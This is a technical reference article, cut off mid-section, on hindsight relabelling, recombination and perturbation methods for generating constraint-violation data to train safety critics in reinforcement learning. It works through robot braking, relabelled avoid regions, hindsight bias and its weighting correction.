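# Counterfactual and hindsight augmentation of constraint-violation data in reinforcement learning

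## Why make violation labels from recorded data?

Counterfactual and hindsight augmentation of constraint-violation data is a group of reinforcement learning techniques for creating examples of unsafe behaviour from recordings in which little or nothing went wrong. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a next state. Training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that picks actions) to increase the total reward. An agent that must also respect safety rules has to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, and it usually learns to do this from examples. To avoid crashing robots to collect these examples, engineers alter recordings they already have. They attach a safety rule that did not apply at the time, splice two recordings together,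 or push a recorded state toward danger and compute what would follow.

### Constraints, costs and recorded experience

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the present state and action alone. The constrained version adds a cost function c and a limit d. As Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the agent has to find the policy π that makes the expected discounted reward as large as possible while the expected discounted cost stays within the limit:

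$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

In the simplest case, the cost function returns 1 when a state breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. Because the limit d applies to an expected value, a positive d restricts only the average. With a limit of 0.01 and no discounting, a policy complies even if it drives into a wall in one episode out of a hundred, at a cost of 1 each time. A rule such as "never touch the wall" therefore needs a limit of zero. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a limit of zero on the sum constrains every state, since costs are never negative and cannot cancel.

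Many training algorithms store the agent's past transitions in a replay buffer and sample from it at random. In the safety method from *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), each stored transition consists of a state, action, next state, reward and cost. Off-policy algorithms can learn from transitions that another policy produced, such as an older version of the agent or a human driver. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset and cannot act to collect more data. Augmentation is possible because an algorithm that can learn from transitions from any source can also learn from transitions that never took place.

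### Breaking a rule, and being unable to avoid breaking it

A robot drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s each second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 4/4 = 1 metre. At 0.9 metres from the wall, the robot has touched nothing and the cost function returns 0. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from there, it hits the wall about 0.68 seconds later at roughly 0.63 m/s.

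A state can be labeled as breaking the constraint now, or as leading to a violation that has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. Researchers call states of the second kind infeasible, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) defines them as states that are unsafe under every policy.

Yang and colleagues work through the same geometry with a car and an obstacle. They write the constraint as a function h that is positive when the rule is broken, here h = −d for a distance d to the wall, and then compute the worst value that h will ever reach under the hardest possible braking:

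$$F(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{2a} - d.$$

For the robot at 0.9 metres, h is −0.9 and F is +0.1. The sign of h gives the violation label and the sign of F gives the infeasibility label. At 1.1 metres, F drops to −0.1, so the robot can stop with ten centimetres to spare.

For a wheeled robot approaching a wall, school physics is enough to calculate the infeasibility label. Nobody has such a formula for a walking robot, and a recording is a poor substitute. A state is infeasible only if every sequence of actions open to the agent leads to a violation, and a recording contains just one sequence. Even a recorded crash doesn't show which states were infeasible. If the wheeled robot starts five metres from the wall and never brakes, it crashes, but only the last metre was infeasible because braking earlier would have stopped it in time.

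In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a safety estimator for a humanoid robot on finite episodes. They assumed that a robot still safe at the end of an episode would remain safe under a well-trained policy, and acknowledged that this can bias the labels. In video of the physical robot, they marked the frame where the fall or collision occurs and the earlier frame where the estimator first predicts that the robot will not recover. The time between these frames is the warning time, which a violation label alone does not provide.

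### How a safety critic learns from transitions

A safety critic is a learned function, nearly always a neural network, that estimates from a state and an action the risk of a present or future violation. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use one as a switch. The robot follows its ordinary task policy as long as the critic's estimate stays at or below a threshold, and above the threshold a second policy, trained to bring the risk down, takes over. They train the critic, as *Learning to be Safe* (2020) did before them, to estimate the discounted probability of a violation:

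$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. If the present state breaks the constraint, c is 1, so the second term vanishes and the value is 1. Otherwise the value is γ times the expected value one step later. Training draws transitions from the buffer, computes the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network, and moves the left-hand side toward it. Risk estimates spread backward from the violating states, one step per update. With γ = 1, the value is the probability of ever violating the constraint. If nothing is random, the value is γ raised to the number of steps before the first violation.

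Suppose the buffer holds a state every tenth of a second and γ is 0.9. The robot at 0.9 metres, braking fully, passes the wall's position between the sixth and seventh steps, so its value is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A robot at 1.3 metres whose policy never brakes hits the wall between the same two steps and gets the same value. The first robot cannot avoid the wall, but the second could by braking. This update rule measures the risk under a particular policy, so it separates feasible from infeasible states only if that policy is about as cautious as possible. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore defines a feasible set for each policy, the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. It keeps the same recursion but replaces the 0-or-1 cost with a number that grows with the size of the violation.

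The other common update rule tracks the worst constraint value along the trajectory. It comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can stay clear of a forbidden set. In its pure form the value of a state is the larger of h now and the best achievable value one step later. Repeated updates of that form need not settle on an answer, so Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version:

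$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it stops, and only the present h counts. This rule is distinctive in taking the minimum over actions, so a positive value means that even the best available actions end in a violation, and the state is labeled infeasible.

But this only works if the discount is close to 1. If distance counts as negative behind the wall, the braking robot at 0.9 metres has a true worst value of +0.1. At γ = 0.99 the formula gives about +0.06, which has the right sign. At γ = 0.9 it gives about −0.21, so an infeasible state is classified as feasible, because the comfortable distances early in the run outweigh the collision at the end. In practice γ starts lower and rises during training, from 0.9 to 0.99 in the version that Chen and colleagues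 use as their baseline. Randomness is a further limit, because the value is rigorously defined only for deterministic dynamics, or for uncertain dynamics with known bounds, according to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Yang and colleagues prefer the worst-value rule when the constraint is continuous, such as a distance to an obstacle, because it uses near misses that a yes-or-no cost discards. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, assume that most applications lack such a distance and give h just two values, one for safe and one for unsafe.

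### Why the recordings hold so few violations

Under either rule, a yes-or-no signal can indicate danger only through transitions that contain a violation. Recordings seldom contain any, most obviously because causing violations on purpose is dangerous or expensive. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "A robot cannot safely crash thousands of times", and no hospital will try arbitrary treatments to see which ones harm patients.

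People also intervene to prevent violations. Xue and colleagues describe engineers collecting data on a robot, with someone stopping it whenever it comes close to a collision. The log then ends in a state that satisfies the constraint, although inertia would have carried the robot into the obstacle if nobody had intervened. In the wall example, the last entry might be 0.9 metres, 2 m/s, cost 0. This is worse than a gap in the data because the most informative state in the log is labelled "safe".

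Violations become rarer during training because a policy has fewer accidents as it improves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) deals with this by storing unsafe transitions in a separate buffer and replaying them long after the policy has stopped producing new ones. This is sensible, but it requires some accidents to store. A cautious data-collecting policy causes a related problem, which *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) illustrates with a robot handling a bag. The safety policy that fills the buffer may never grasp the bag, so the critic gets almost no training data on dragging it along the table, which is the sort of action the task policy will propose.

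A critic trained only on safe data can learn to rate every situation as equally safe. If c is 0 in every transition, the probability rule reduces to Q(s,a) = γE[Q(s′,a′)]. A function that is zero everywhere satisfies this equation, so the critic can reach zero training error while giving a robot at 0.9 metres the same rating as one parked in the middle of the room. The worst-value rule with a two-valued h fails in the same way, with the "safe" value everywhere in place of zero. A true distance signal helps, but the critic can still underestimate the danger. If the operator's stop counts as an ordinary end of the episode, the worst value in that run is −0.9, and the critic rates a robot that was about to crash as if it would have stayed 0.9 metres clear.

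The braking test that Hao and colleagues ran gives some reason to doubt that the network could extrapolate to the boundary. Their learned boundary followed the reference curve over most of the range of distances and speeds, but the larger errors appeared in regions that training had explored sparsely. Their agent was free to crash in a simulator, whereas a log without violations contains no data from the far side of the boundary.

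One way around the shortage, without inventing data, is to accept some failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that an agent which learns purely online, from only a failure signal, must fail a few times. Another way is to provoke violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues assume that a set of deliberately collected violations is available, and Chen and colleagues push their humanoid toward unsafe states at the start of each episode. Where a simulator is good enough, or the hardware is cheap enough to risk breaking, provoking violations is probably better than making labels from recorded data, because the outcomes come from the system itself.

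The remaining option is to make the critic pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the critic's training that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the buffer. But unfamiliar actions are often harmless, such as braking harder than any driver in the log, and the added term provides no information about where the constraint boundary lies.

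### Three ways to alter a recording

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) provides a scheme that covers all the methods in this field. A transition is treated as a set of variables, some of which influence others. A method changes one or more of these variables, keeps the recorded value of everything that does not depend on the change, and recomputes the rest. The title uses "counterfactual" loosely, as the names of such methods often do, to mean any recombined or altered data. Strictly, a counterfactual is what would have happened in one recorded case if something had been different and all random factors had been the same.

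The smallest change to recorded data is to keep the motion and change the rule. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, store every trajectory twice with the same states and actions, once with forbidden regions that it missed and once with regions that it entered. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, treat any recorded camera image as a possible example of failure and train the safety value to measure how close the robot will come to it. They train inside a learned world model, so their method also depends on that model.

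Pitis and colleagues recombine parts of different recordings. They split the state into factors, which are components such as a single object or one robot arm. When two arms are too far apart to affect each other, the method combines the left arm's movement from one recording with the right arm's movement from another. A mask, which is a table of the factors that influence one another at a given moment, determines which swaps the method allows.

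PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues, starts from recorded states, adds random noise to the policy's actions, and uses a learned dynamics model to predict where the robot would go.

A method that recomputes more of the transition needs more assumptions. When an assumption fails, the update rules pass the wrong label back to earlier states, just as they pass back correct labels.

| Family | What changes | What the method reuses | What it must recompute | What must be true |
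|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, as in Li and Zitnik | The constraint, such as the place or size of a forbidden region | All states, actions and next states | The violation labels | The constraint had no influence on the recorded motion, and the recorded states contain enough to evaluate the new rule |
| Recombining, as in Pitis and colleagues | Some factors, with values from a second recording | Each factor's own recorded next value | The mask for the new combination, and the reward and cost of the joined state | The swapped factors and the rest do not influence each other, either in the two recordings or in the new combination |
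| Perturbing, as in Xue and colleagues | An action, or the state itself | The recorded starting state, or whatever part of it stays as it was | The next states, from a dynamics model, and then their costs | The dynamics model and the cost function are accurate where the perturbation leads, including places with no recorded data |

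## How can an old trajectory be relabelled with a constraint that never applied?

Hindsight relabelling began as a way to learn from missed goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard learning algorithm learns almost nothing from this shot because it earned no reward. But the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and an algorithm can learn this from the existing recording.

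Hindsight Experience Replay trains a policy and a value function that take the goal as an extra input. The agent pursues one goal during an episode, and the replay buffer stores each transition with that goal and the matching reward. The algorithm then picks other goals. In the simplest version, it uses only the state in which the episode ended. It recomputes the reward of every transition for the new goal and stores the transition again, with the same states and actions. In one test, the agent had to turn a row of random bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit per step, and it received the same penalty at each step until the pattern matched. Deep Q-learning solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

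Andrychowicz and colleagues justify relabelling a trajectory with a new goal by noting that the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) adds that relabelling requires access to the reward function, to compute rewards for a goal the agent wasn't pursuing. Relabelling also requires an off-policy algorithm, because the policy would often have acted differently under the new goal.

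Relabelling can change the avoid region instead of the goal. Suppose a robot has crossed an empty floor. If an engineer later marks a forbidden box across its path, the recording contains a violation. If the box is beside the path, the recording shows how to get past it. A safety critic that takes the box as an additional input can learn from both versions.

The two versions give the learner an example of failure as well as success, which goal relabelling usually doesn't. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that methods which imitate relabelled trajectories use them only as successes. For example, a shot that missed the net is relabelled as a good shot at another target, so the learner gets no signal that it was a bad shot at the net.

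### Storing every trajectory twice

Li and Zitnik built their method, the Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT), around pairs of this kind. They start from recordings without rewards or costs and process each trajectory as follows:

1. Draw one or more boxes. The centre of each is a random point in the state space, and its width is a random number between zero and a chosen maximum.
2. Check every recorded state against every box. If no state lies inside a box, store the trajectory with these boxes and the mark 1, for "avoided". Otherwise store it with the mark 0.
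3. Copy the trajectory and draw new boxes for the copy. Keep redrawing until the mark comes out the other way.
4. Store the copy with its own boxes and the opposite mark.

Both copies also have the final state relabelled as the goal, so only the difference in their boxes can account for one being marked 1 and the other 0.

The check in step 2 covers only recorded states. The widths start at zero, so some boxes will be thin enough for a trajectory to cross between two recorded states and be wrongly labelled as having avoided them. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s and recorded ten times a second travels 20 centimetres between recorded states. Checking the line between consecutive states would catch most of these cases.

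RADT is a policy with no safety critic. It is a transformer, the type of sequence model behind most language models. Its input starts with the mark, the boxes and the goal, followed by the states and actions so far, and its output is the next action. During training, the relabelling sets the mark. When the robot is in use, the mark is always 1, to prompt actions like those in trajectories that avoided their boxes. Li and Zitnik also train the network to predict at each step whether the current state lies inside a box. This is an ordinary violation label, and producing it takes no extra work.

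Randomly placed boxes are often far from the path, so the network learns little from them. For a robot arm in open space, Li and Zitnik therefore centre the boxes in hollows of the trajectory. They compute two outlines of the recorded points, one that follows the dents and one that stretches across them like a rubber band. Points that lie only on the dented outline mark a hollow, and they place the box's centre between the two points at its mouth. The arm then appears to have curved around the box on purpose. In mazes, they draw centres only from places the agent can reach, so that the network learns to distinguish avoid regions from walls.

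### How well the relabelled policy avoids its boxes

In the main test, a simulated arm must bring its gripper to a target while keeping out of a box. The training data were 2 million steps from a policy that chose actions at random, relabelled with boxes up to 0.16 wide. Li and Zitnik measured the share of time steps spent inside the box (the normalised cost) and the share of episodes in which the gripper reached the target. Each figure below averages three training runs, with 60 episodes per evaluation.

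The strongest competitor, AM-Lag, learns from an explicit cost function. It takes the centre of the box as an input, but the size of the box appears only in the cost function. Li and Zitnik therefore retrained AM-Lag on new data for every width, while they used the same RADT network for all widths.

| Box width | Normalised cost, RADT | Normalised cost, retrained AM-Lag | Target reached, RADT | Target reached, retrained AM-Lag |
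|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.989 | 0.950 |
| 0.18 | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.255 | 0.983 | 0.955 |
| 0.22 | 0.247 | 0.387 | 0.989 | 0.944 |
| 0.24 | 0.409 | 0.457 | 1.000 | 0.964 |

At width 0.20, RADT's cost is 36% lower than the best retrained competitor's, although RADT was never trained on a box that large. At 0.16, the size it was trained on, its cost is more than four times AM-Lag's. Li and Zitnik do not rank avoiding the box above reaching the target, so they count the two methods as incomparable at this width, but anyone who treats the box as a safety constraint would pick AM-Lag. RADT's advantage at larger widths is due in large part to AM-Lag's poor performance there. At 0.24, RADT reaches every target, but the arm spends 41% of its time inside the box.

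Much of RADT's ability does seem to come from the relabelling. When Li and Zitnik trained it with the boxes that were present during data collection, the cost at width 0.16 rose from 0.049 to 0.372. Training with only the avoided copies and no mark gave a cost of 0.614, about as bad as with both copies and no mark (0.629). So the training data needs to include the trajectories that entered a box and mark which ones they are.

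The share of time steps in violation is a lenient measure for a rule that allows no violations, so Li and Zitnik also ran a maze test in which an episode ended in failure as soon as the agent entered an avoid region. With one avoid region, RADT failed in 10.3% of episodes and AM-Lag in 11.3%. With seven, RADT failed in 59.1% and AM-Lag in 56.3%. Neither policy is nearly safe enough for settings where a single entry does harm.

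The training was also not fully offline, because Li and Zitnik ran the current network in the environment every 100 training steps. They kept the version with the lowest cost among those that reached the target about as often as the most successful one. They chose versions of the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but on a physical robot these trial runs would cause the violations that relabelling is supposed to make unnecessary.

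### Using any recorded image as a failure

A constraint can be drawn as a box only in a state space with suitable coordinates, and a robot that works from camera images has no obvious coordinates for "chocolates on the wrong part of the table". AnySafe, a system by Agrawal and colleagues, lets the user specify the constraint with a photograph of the unwanted outcome. During training, it uses images drawn at random from the recordings in place of the user's photograph.

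The system needs a way to tell how close the robot is to the failure in the picture. A world model compresses each camera image into a vector z and predicts how actions change that vector. A second, smaller network, the projector, maps these vectors to new ones whose similarity is meant to reflect physical closeness. Agrawal and colleagues trained it on pairs of images with known positions, which gave them a target value for how similar each pair should be. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. With the signs arranged as in the worst-value rule of the previous section, so that high values mean danger, the safety value for a constraint image with vector z_c satisfies

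$$V(z; z_c) = (1-\gamma)\,\text{sim}(z, z_c) + \gamma \max\Big\{\text{sim}(z, z_c),\ \min_{a} \mathbb{E}\big[V(z'; z_c)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here sim is the similarity after projection. Ignoring the discount, V is the greatest similarity to the failure image that the robot will reach even if it does its best to stay away. The recordings supply the starting points and the constraints, and the world model supplies the outcomes by predicting the next vector z′.

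Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold for how similar is too similar with conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds from examples. In a simulated driving task, they used 3,000 held-out images and counted two images as the same failure if the car's positions were within half a metre. They chose the threshold so that about 99.5% of these matching pairs score above it. New matching pairs from the same source will then score above it with at least that probability. This guarantee covers only the similarity measure. Agrawal and colleagues also apply the threshold to the learned value V and assume that V's errors are marginal, which is a large assumption for a value trained by reinforcement learning inside a learned model.

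The AnySafe paper tested the result on 50 constraint images, comparing the method's classification of states as safe or unsafe with a near-exact numerical solution. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states, was 0.942. Without the projector it fell to 0.755, so the world model's own vectors are a poor guide to danger. It fell to 0.845 when training used nine typical images as constraints instead of images from the whole dataset, so the range of images used for relabelling evidently matters. Few operators of a real robot would give missed dangers and false alarms the same weight, as balanced accuracy does.

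AnySafe's fallback policy kept the car out of the failure region from 92.4% of 250 starting states in which a safe path existed. A version with direct access to the car's position and heading did so from 98.8%. Both versions trained on varied constraints, so the gap probably comes from working with images and a world model, and the relabelling itself seems to reduce performance very little.

In the physical trial, a person steered a Franka robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeps that brought the chocolates close to the place shown in a constraint image, then replayed the same commands with the safety filter on. The chocolates came within the threshold distance less than 2% of the time. For comparison, they trained three filters, each for one fixed region of the table. When the constraint image showed a place between two of these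 regions, only AnySafe gave a warning.

AnySafe's projector needs detailed labels, which for the arm were the positions of objects in 300 trajectories. AnySafe can also adapt only to images from the world model's training data, which limits what this kind of relabelling can do about missing violations. A pile of chocolates in the wrong place looks like any other pile of chocolates, so recordings contain plenty of suitable images. But if no recording shows a smashed glass, no image of one can serve as the constraint. RADT's boxes have a similar limit, since a trajectory can only enter a region that the robot visited.

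### Relabelling with a different cost limit

A constraint can also cap the total cost of an episode, in which case relabelling can change the limit. If a recorded drive spent seven seconds outside its lane, at a cost of 1 per second, its total cost of 7 breaks a limit of 5 but meets a limit of 10. The stored costs are enough to check the drive against any limit.

For a critic the change is harder than this arithmetic suggests. A critic estimates the cost still to come, which depends on how the policy will behave, and a policy that may spend 10 behaves differently from one that may spend 5. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by training one policy that takes the limit ε as an input. They collect data under a handful of limits and estimate the values for all the others. To do so, they assume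 that the value splits into two parts:

$$Q(s,a \mid \varepsilon) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(\varepsilon).$$

The vector ψ describes the situation and the action, and the vector z describes the effect of the limit. If z is also close to a polynomial in ε, then an error bound holds for limits that never occurred in the data, and the bound shrinks as the number of recorded limits grows. This assumption is plausible when behaviour changes gradually with the limit. It is less plausible for a robot that can take a shortcut through mud at a cost of 8, because the robot switches abruptly from going round the mud to going through it when the limit passes 8, and no low-degree polynomial fits such a jump well.

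These relabelling methods all require stored costs. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) studies the case in which both the cost function and the limit are hidden and people only accept or reject whole trajectories. Relabelling for a new limit is then mostly impossible. If costs are never negative, a rejected trajectory would also fail under a stricter limit and an accepted one would also pass under a looser limit, but the labels don't show how narrowly an accepted trajectory passed.

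### Boxes that can be crossed and walls that cannot

For a constraint k, relabelling is valid if the constraint does not change the dynamics,

$$P(s' \mid s, a, k) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$

and if its cost is a known function of quantities in the recording. In the vocabulary of Pitis and colleagues, the constraint is then a factor that influences none of the others, which makes relabelling a special case of swapping factors. A speed limit, a no-go zone painted on a factory floor and the forbidden patch of table in the AnySafe trial all satisfy the equation as far as the robot's own motion goes. For the cost, the recording must hold the right quantities. A log of gripper positions cannot show whether the arm's elbow passed through a new box.

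A solid obstacle violates the equation, because a robot that runs into a wall stops. Li and Zitnik deliberately made their boxes passable. An earlier dataset for the same arm task used solid boxes, and they object that none of its trajectories went through one. An arm that tried to push through got stuck at the edge and missed its target, so every successful trajectory went around the box. With passable boxes, a method can learn to reach the target without learning to avoid the box, so the experiment can measure the two abilities separately. They also give the practical example of a road that a car could take but should avoid on a particular day because of construction.

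Relabelling with solid obstacles still works for the part of a recording up to the collision. If a robot was recorded driving three metres across an empty floor and a wall is added afterwards at 1.5 metres, every recorded state beyond the wall is wrong, because the real robot would have stopped there, bounced off or fallen over. The wall would have changed nothing before contact, so the recording gives the time and speed of the collision correctly. That is enough for a critic that estimates the probability of a violation, because its update rule does not use anything that follows a violation. One can therefore cut the recording at the first state inside the wall and use what remains.

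Cutting the trajectory works less well with other training signals. A cost that counts time steps inside the forbidden region, like the one in the RADT experiments, has no clear meaning for a wall, since a robot might touch it for an instant or stay pressed against it for a minute. The worst-value rule gives the right sign but an unrealistic magnitude, because the recorded path continues into the wall to a depth that no robot could reach.

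Cutting the recording at the point of contact does not help if the obstacle would have changed the recording before then. Other drivers would have steered around it, and the robot's camera would have shown it, whereas the old recording shows an empty floor. A critic that receives the obstacle's coordinates as a separate input can still learn from this data, but a critic that must detect obstacles from camera images learns that open floor is dangerous.

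Relabelling can also go wrong when it removes a constraint that did apply. If a robot spun its wheels against a wall, an engineer cannot relabel the recording as though the wall were absent, because without the wall the robot would have kept moving.

### Hindsight bias

A constraint can reveal the outcome of a trajectory even if it doesn't affect the dynamics. If someone chooses the avoid region after seeing where the robot went, the choice carries information about chance events that the robot could not have foreseen, so a critic trained on such choices learns the wrong probabilities.

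Suppose an action leads to cell X, Y or Z with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The true risk of this action is 0.1 when X is the avoid region. Suppose also that we have 300 recordings of the action, of which 30 end in X, 240 in Y and 30 in Z, and we relabel them in three ways.

| Rule for choosing regions | Examples with X as the region, entered | Examples with X as the region, missed | Learned risk for X |
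|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cell that the robot entered | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| The entered cell, plus one of the two missed cells drawn evenly | 30 | 135 | 10/55, about 0.18 |
| One cell drawn evenly, whatever the outcome | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |

If relabelling uses only cells the robot entered, X is the avoid region in exactly those recordings that end in X, so the critic estimates that the action always leads there. Adding a cell the robot missed lowers the estimate, because half of the 270 recordings that end elsewhere now contribute X as a missed region. The estimate is still too high because the other half contribute a different cell and so are missing from the examples for X. The estimate is correct only if the avoid region is drawn independently of where the robot ended up.

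The error from this pairing grows with the number of regions. With 100 equally likely cells, the true risk for each is 0.01. Each cell appears as the entered region in one recording in 100, and as the missed region equally often, so the critic learns a risk of 0.5 for every cell. In these examples the critic always overestimates the risk, because each recording enters exactly one cell. Real trajectories pass through many regions but get only a few of them as labels, so the estimate can err in either direction.

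An inflated risk estimate matters when the safety critic works as a switch, as in the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues. With a switching threshold of 0.15, the critic in the paired scheme blocks an action that it should allow. The critic trained on entered cells is worse, because it assigns a risk of 1 both to an action that leads to X one time in ten and to one that leads there nine times in ten.

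These figures describe a critic that estimates a probability. RADT makes its pairs in the same one-to-one way, but it imitates recorded actions, given a mark and a set of boxes, instead of estimating risk. The figure of 0.18 therefore can't be used to predict its behaviour, though skewed sampling can still influence which actions it imitates. This is of little concern in the one task where Li and Zitnik have random transitions, a model of 15 genes switching each other on and off. They drew the avoid regions from the eight most frequent states in the whole dataset, without looking at how each trajectory ended. About half of the trajectories avoided their region, so the redrawing step was unnecessary. AnySafe also avoids the problem because it draws its failure images from the entire dataset.

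When goals are relabelled, the same bias makes the agent take too many risks. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes it as survivorship bias. When a random event keeps the robot from reaching a goal, hindsight replay assigns the trajectory a different goal, so the failure never counts against the original one. In the paper's traffic-light simulation, an agent trained with hindsight replay learned to run the red light.

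Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, show that hindsight replay has no bias if the state and action fully determine the next state and every goal is reachable from every starting state. Transitions then involve no luck, so the choice of goal can't reveal any. They also show how bias arises by adding one action to an arbitrary finite environment. The action moves the agent to a random state and keeps it there. Hindsight replay credits the action with reaching whichever state the agent lands in, and they prove that this overestimates the action's value for every goal. In their experiments, the agent learned to always choose this action.

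### Correcting the bias

Early attempts to fix the problem focused on the agent's actions. *ARCHER* (2018) attributes the problem to the assumption that the policy would have acted the same way under the new goal, and compensates by giving relabelled experience different rewards from real experience. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) learns about one goal from behaviour aimed at another by using importance sampling, which weights each example by how much more or less often it should have occurred. According to Blier and Ollivier, a similar bias remains. Correcting for actions cannot be enough, because the estimates in the three-cell example are wrong even though it contains only one action.

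Schramm and colleagues find a related error in Bias-Corrected HER, a method from 2021. Its proof assumes that the next state is independent of the goal. The goal has no effect on the next state, but hindsight replay picks the goal from the states that follow, so the goal gives information about the next state. The condition that Andrychowicz and colleagues stated rules out only a causal influence of the goal on the next state. For the critic to be unbiased, the two must also be statistically independent, or training must correct for the dependence.

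The direct remedy is to draw goals or regions without regard to the outcome. Blier and Ollivier do this for goals, but the agent almost never reaches a randomly chosen goal, which is the problem relabelling was invented to solve. They therefore shrink the goal to a single point, where they can calculate the reward's average contribution exactly without waiting for the agent to reach the goal. The resulting algorithm is unbiased, but its estimates are noisier than those of hindsight replay. For avoid regions, rare hits are often less of a problem because a region occupies space, and a fair number of trajectories will happen to pass through a box that fills a tenth of the room.

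One can also keep the convenient choice and weight the examples. In the three-cell case with pairs, each missed cell had a one-in-two chance of being drawn, so counting every missed example twice restores the balance: 30/(30 + 270) is 0.1. In a task with many steps nobody knows these chances in advance. Schramm and colleagues train a network to estimate them, and mix goals taken from hindsight with goals drawn evenly from all possible ones. In simplified notation, the weight of an example is

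$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha f(g \mid s,a) + (1-\alpha) f(g \mid s')},$$

where f is the probability that hindsight would pick the goal g, judged either before the outcome (from s and a) or after it (from s′), and α is the share of evenly drawn goals. Without the even draws, α would be 0 and the weight would require dividing by zero whenever the new state rules the goal out.

The same weights work for an avoid region. If half of the examples for X come from hindsight and half from an independent draw, the robot ends in X in all of the first half and 10% of the second, or 55% overall. Examples that end in X get the weight 0.1/(0.05 + 0.5), about 0.18, and the others get 0.1/0.05 = 2. The weighted shares are then 0.1 and 0.9, which match the independent draw. The identity behind the weights holds for any function of the next state, so a cost can replace the reward.

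In simulation, the corrected method, USHER, waited at the red light. A robot that threw a ball in occasional wind hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with plain hindsight replay. On a physical wheeled robot whose short route was blocked, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and hindsight replay reached 4. That difference is too small to show which method is better, although the gap in simulation was large (nearly 100% against about 50%). USHER also needs about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update.

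In practice the correction is only partial. Large weights make training unstable, so Schramm and colleagues clip them, and they got the best performance with a range of roughly 0.77 to 1.3. Both weights in the example above, 0.18 and 2, fall outside that range. Rare outcomes need the most extreme weights, and a safety critic is mostly used to predict rare outcomes, so clipping does more harm with avoid regions than it did in the ball-throwing task. The proof also assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. This was not true in the throwing task, because the simulator set the wind at the start of each trajectory and the state did not include it. USHER still did better than hindsight replay there, but it underestimated its own reward.

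## How can parts of separate recordings be combined into a new unsafe state?

Relabelling can only mark violations in places the robot visited. Many safety rules are about the distance between two moving objects, and a log of careful driving may never include a moment when they are close together. Recombination creates such a moment by taking each object's movement from a different recording.

Suppose a warehouse robot and a forklift share a straight aisle, and a rule requires them to stay at least 1 metre apart. In one recording, the robot moves from the 2.0-metre mark to the 2.5-metre mark while the forklift is at the far end. In another, the forklift moves from the 3.2-metre mark to the 3.0-metre mark while the robot sits on its charger. Neither recording breaks the rule. Combining the robot's movement from the first recording with the forklift's from the second shrinks the gap between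 them from 1.2 to 0.5 metres, which breaks the rule. The vehicles never touch, so both would plausibly have moved as they did in the recordings.

To use this trick on thousands of recordings, an algorithm must detect when the trick is plausible. Pitis and colleagues built such an algorithm, CoDA (counterfactual data augmentation), on a causal model that changes from place to place.

### Things that could interact but currently don't

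A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable. In the notation of *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation* (2020), each equation has the form

$$Y_i = f_i(X_i, U_i),$$

where X_i stands for the variables that directly cause Y_i, called its parents, and U_i for chance and everything the model leaves out. The equation for the robot's next position in the aisle might be

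$$x_R' = f_R(x_R,\ a,\ x_F,\ u_R).$$

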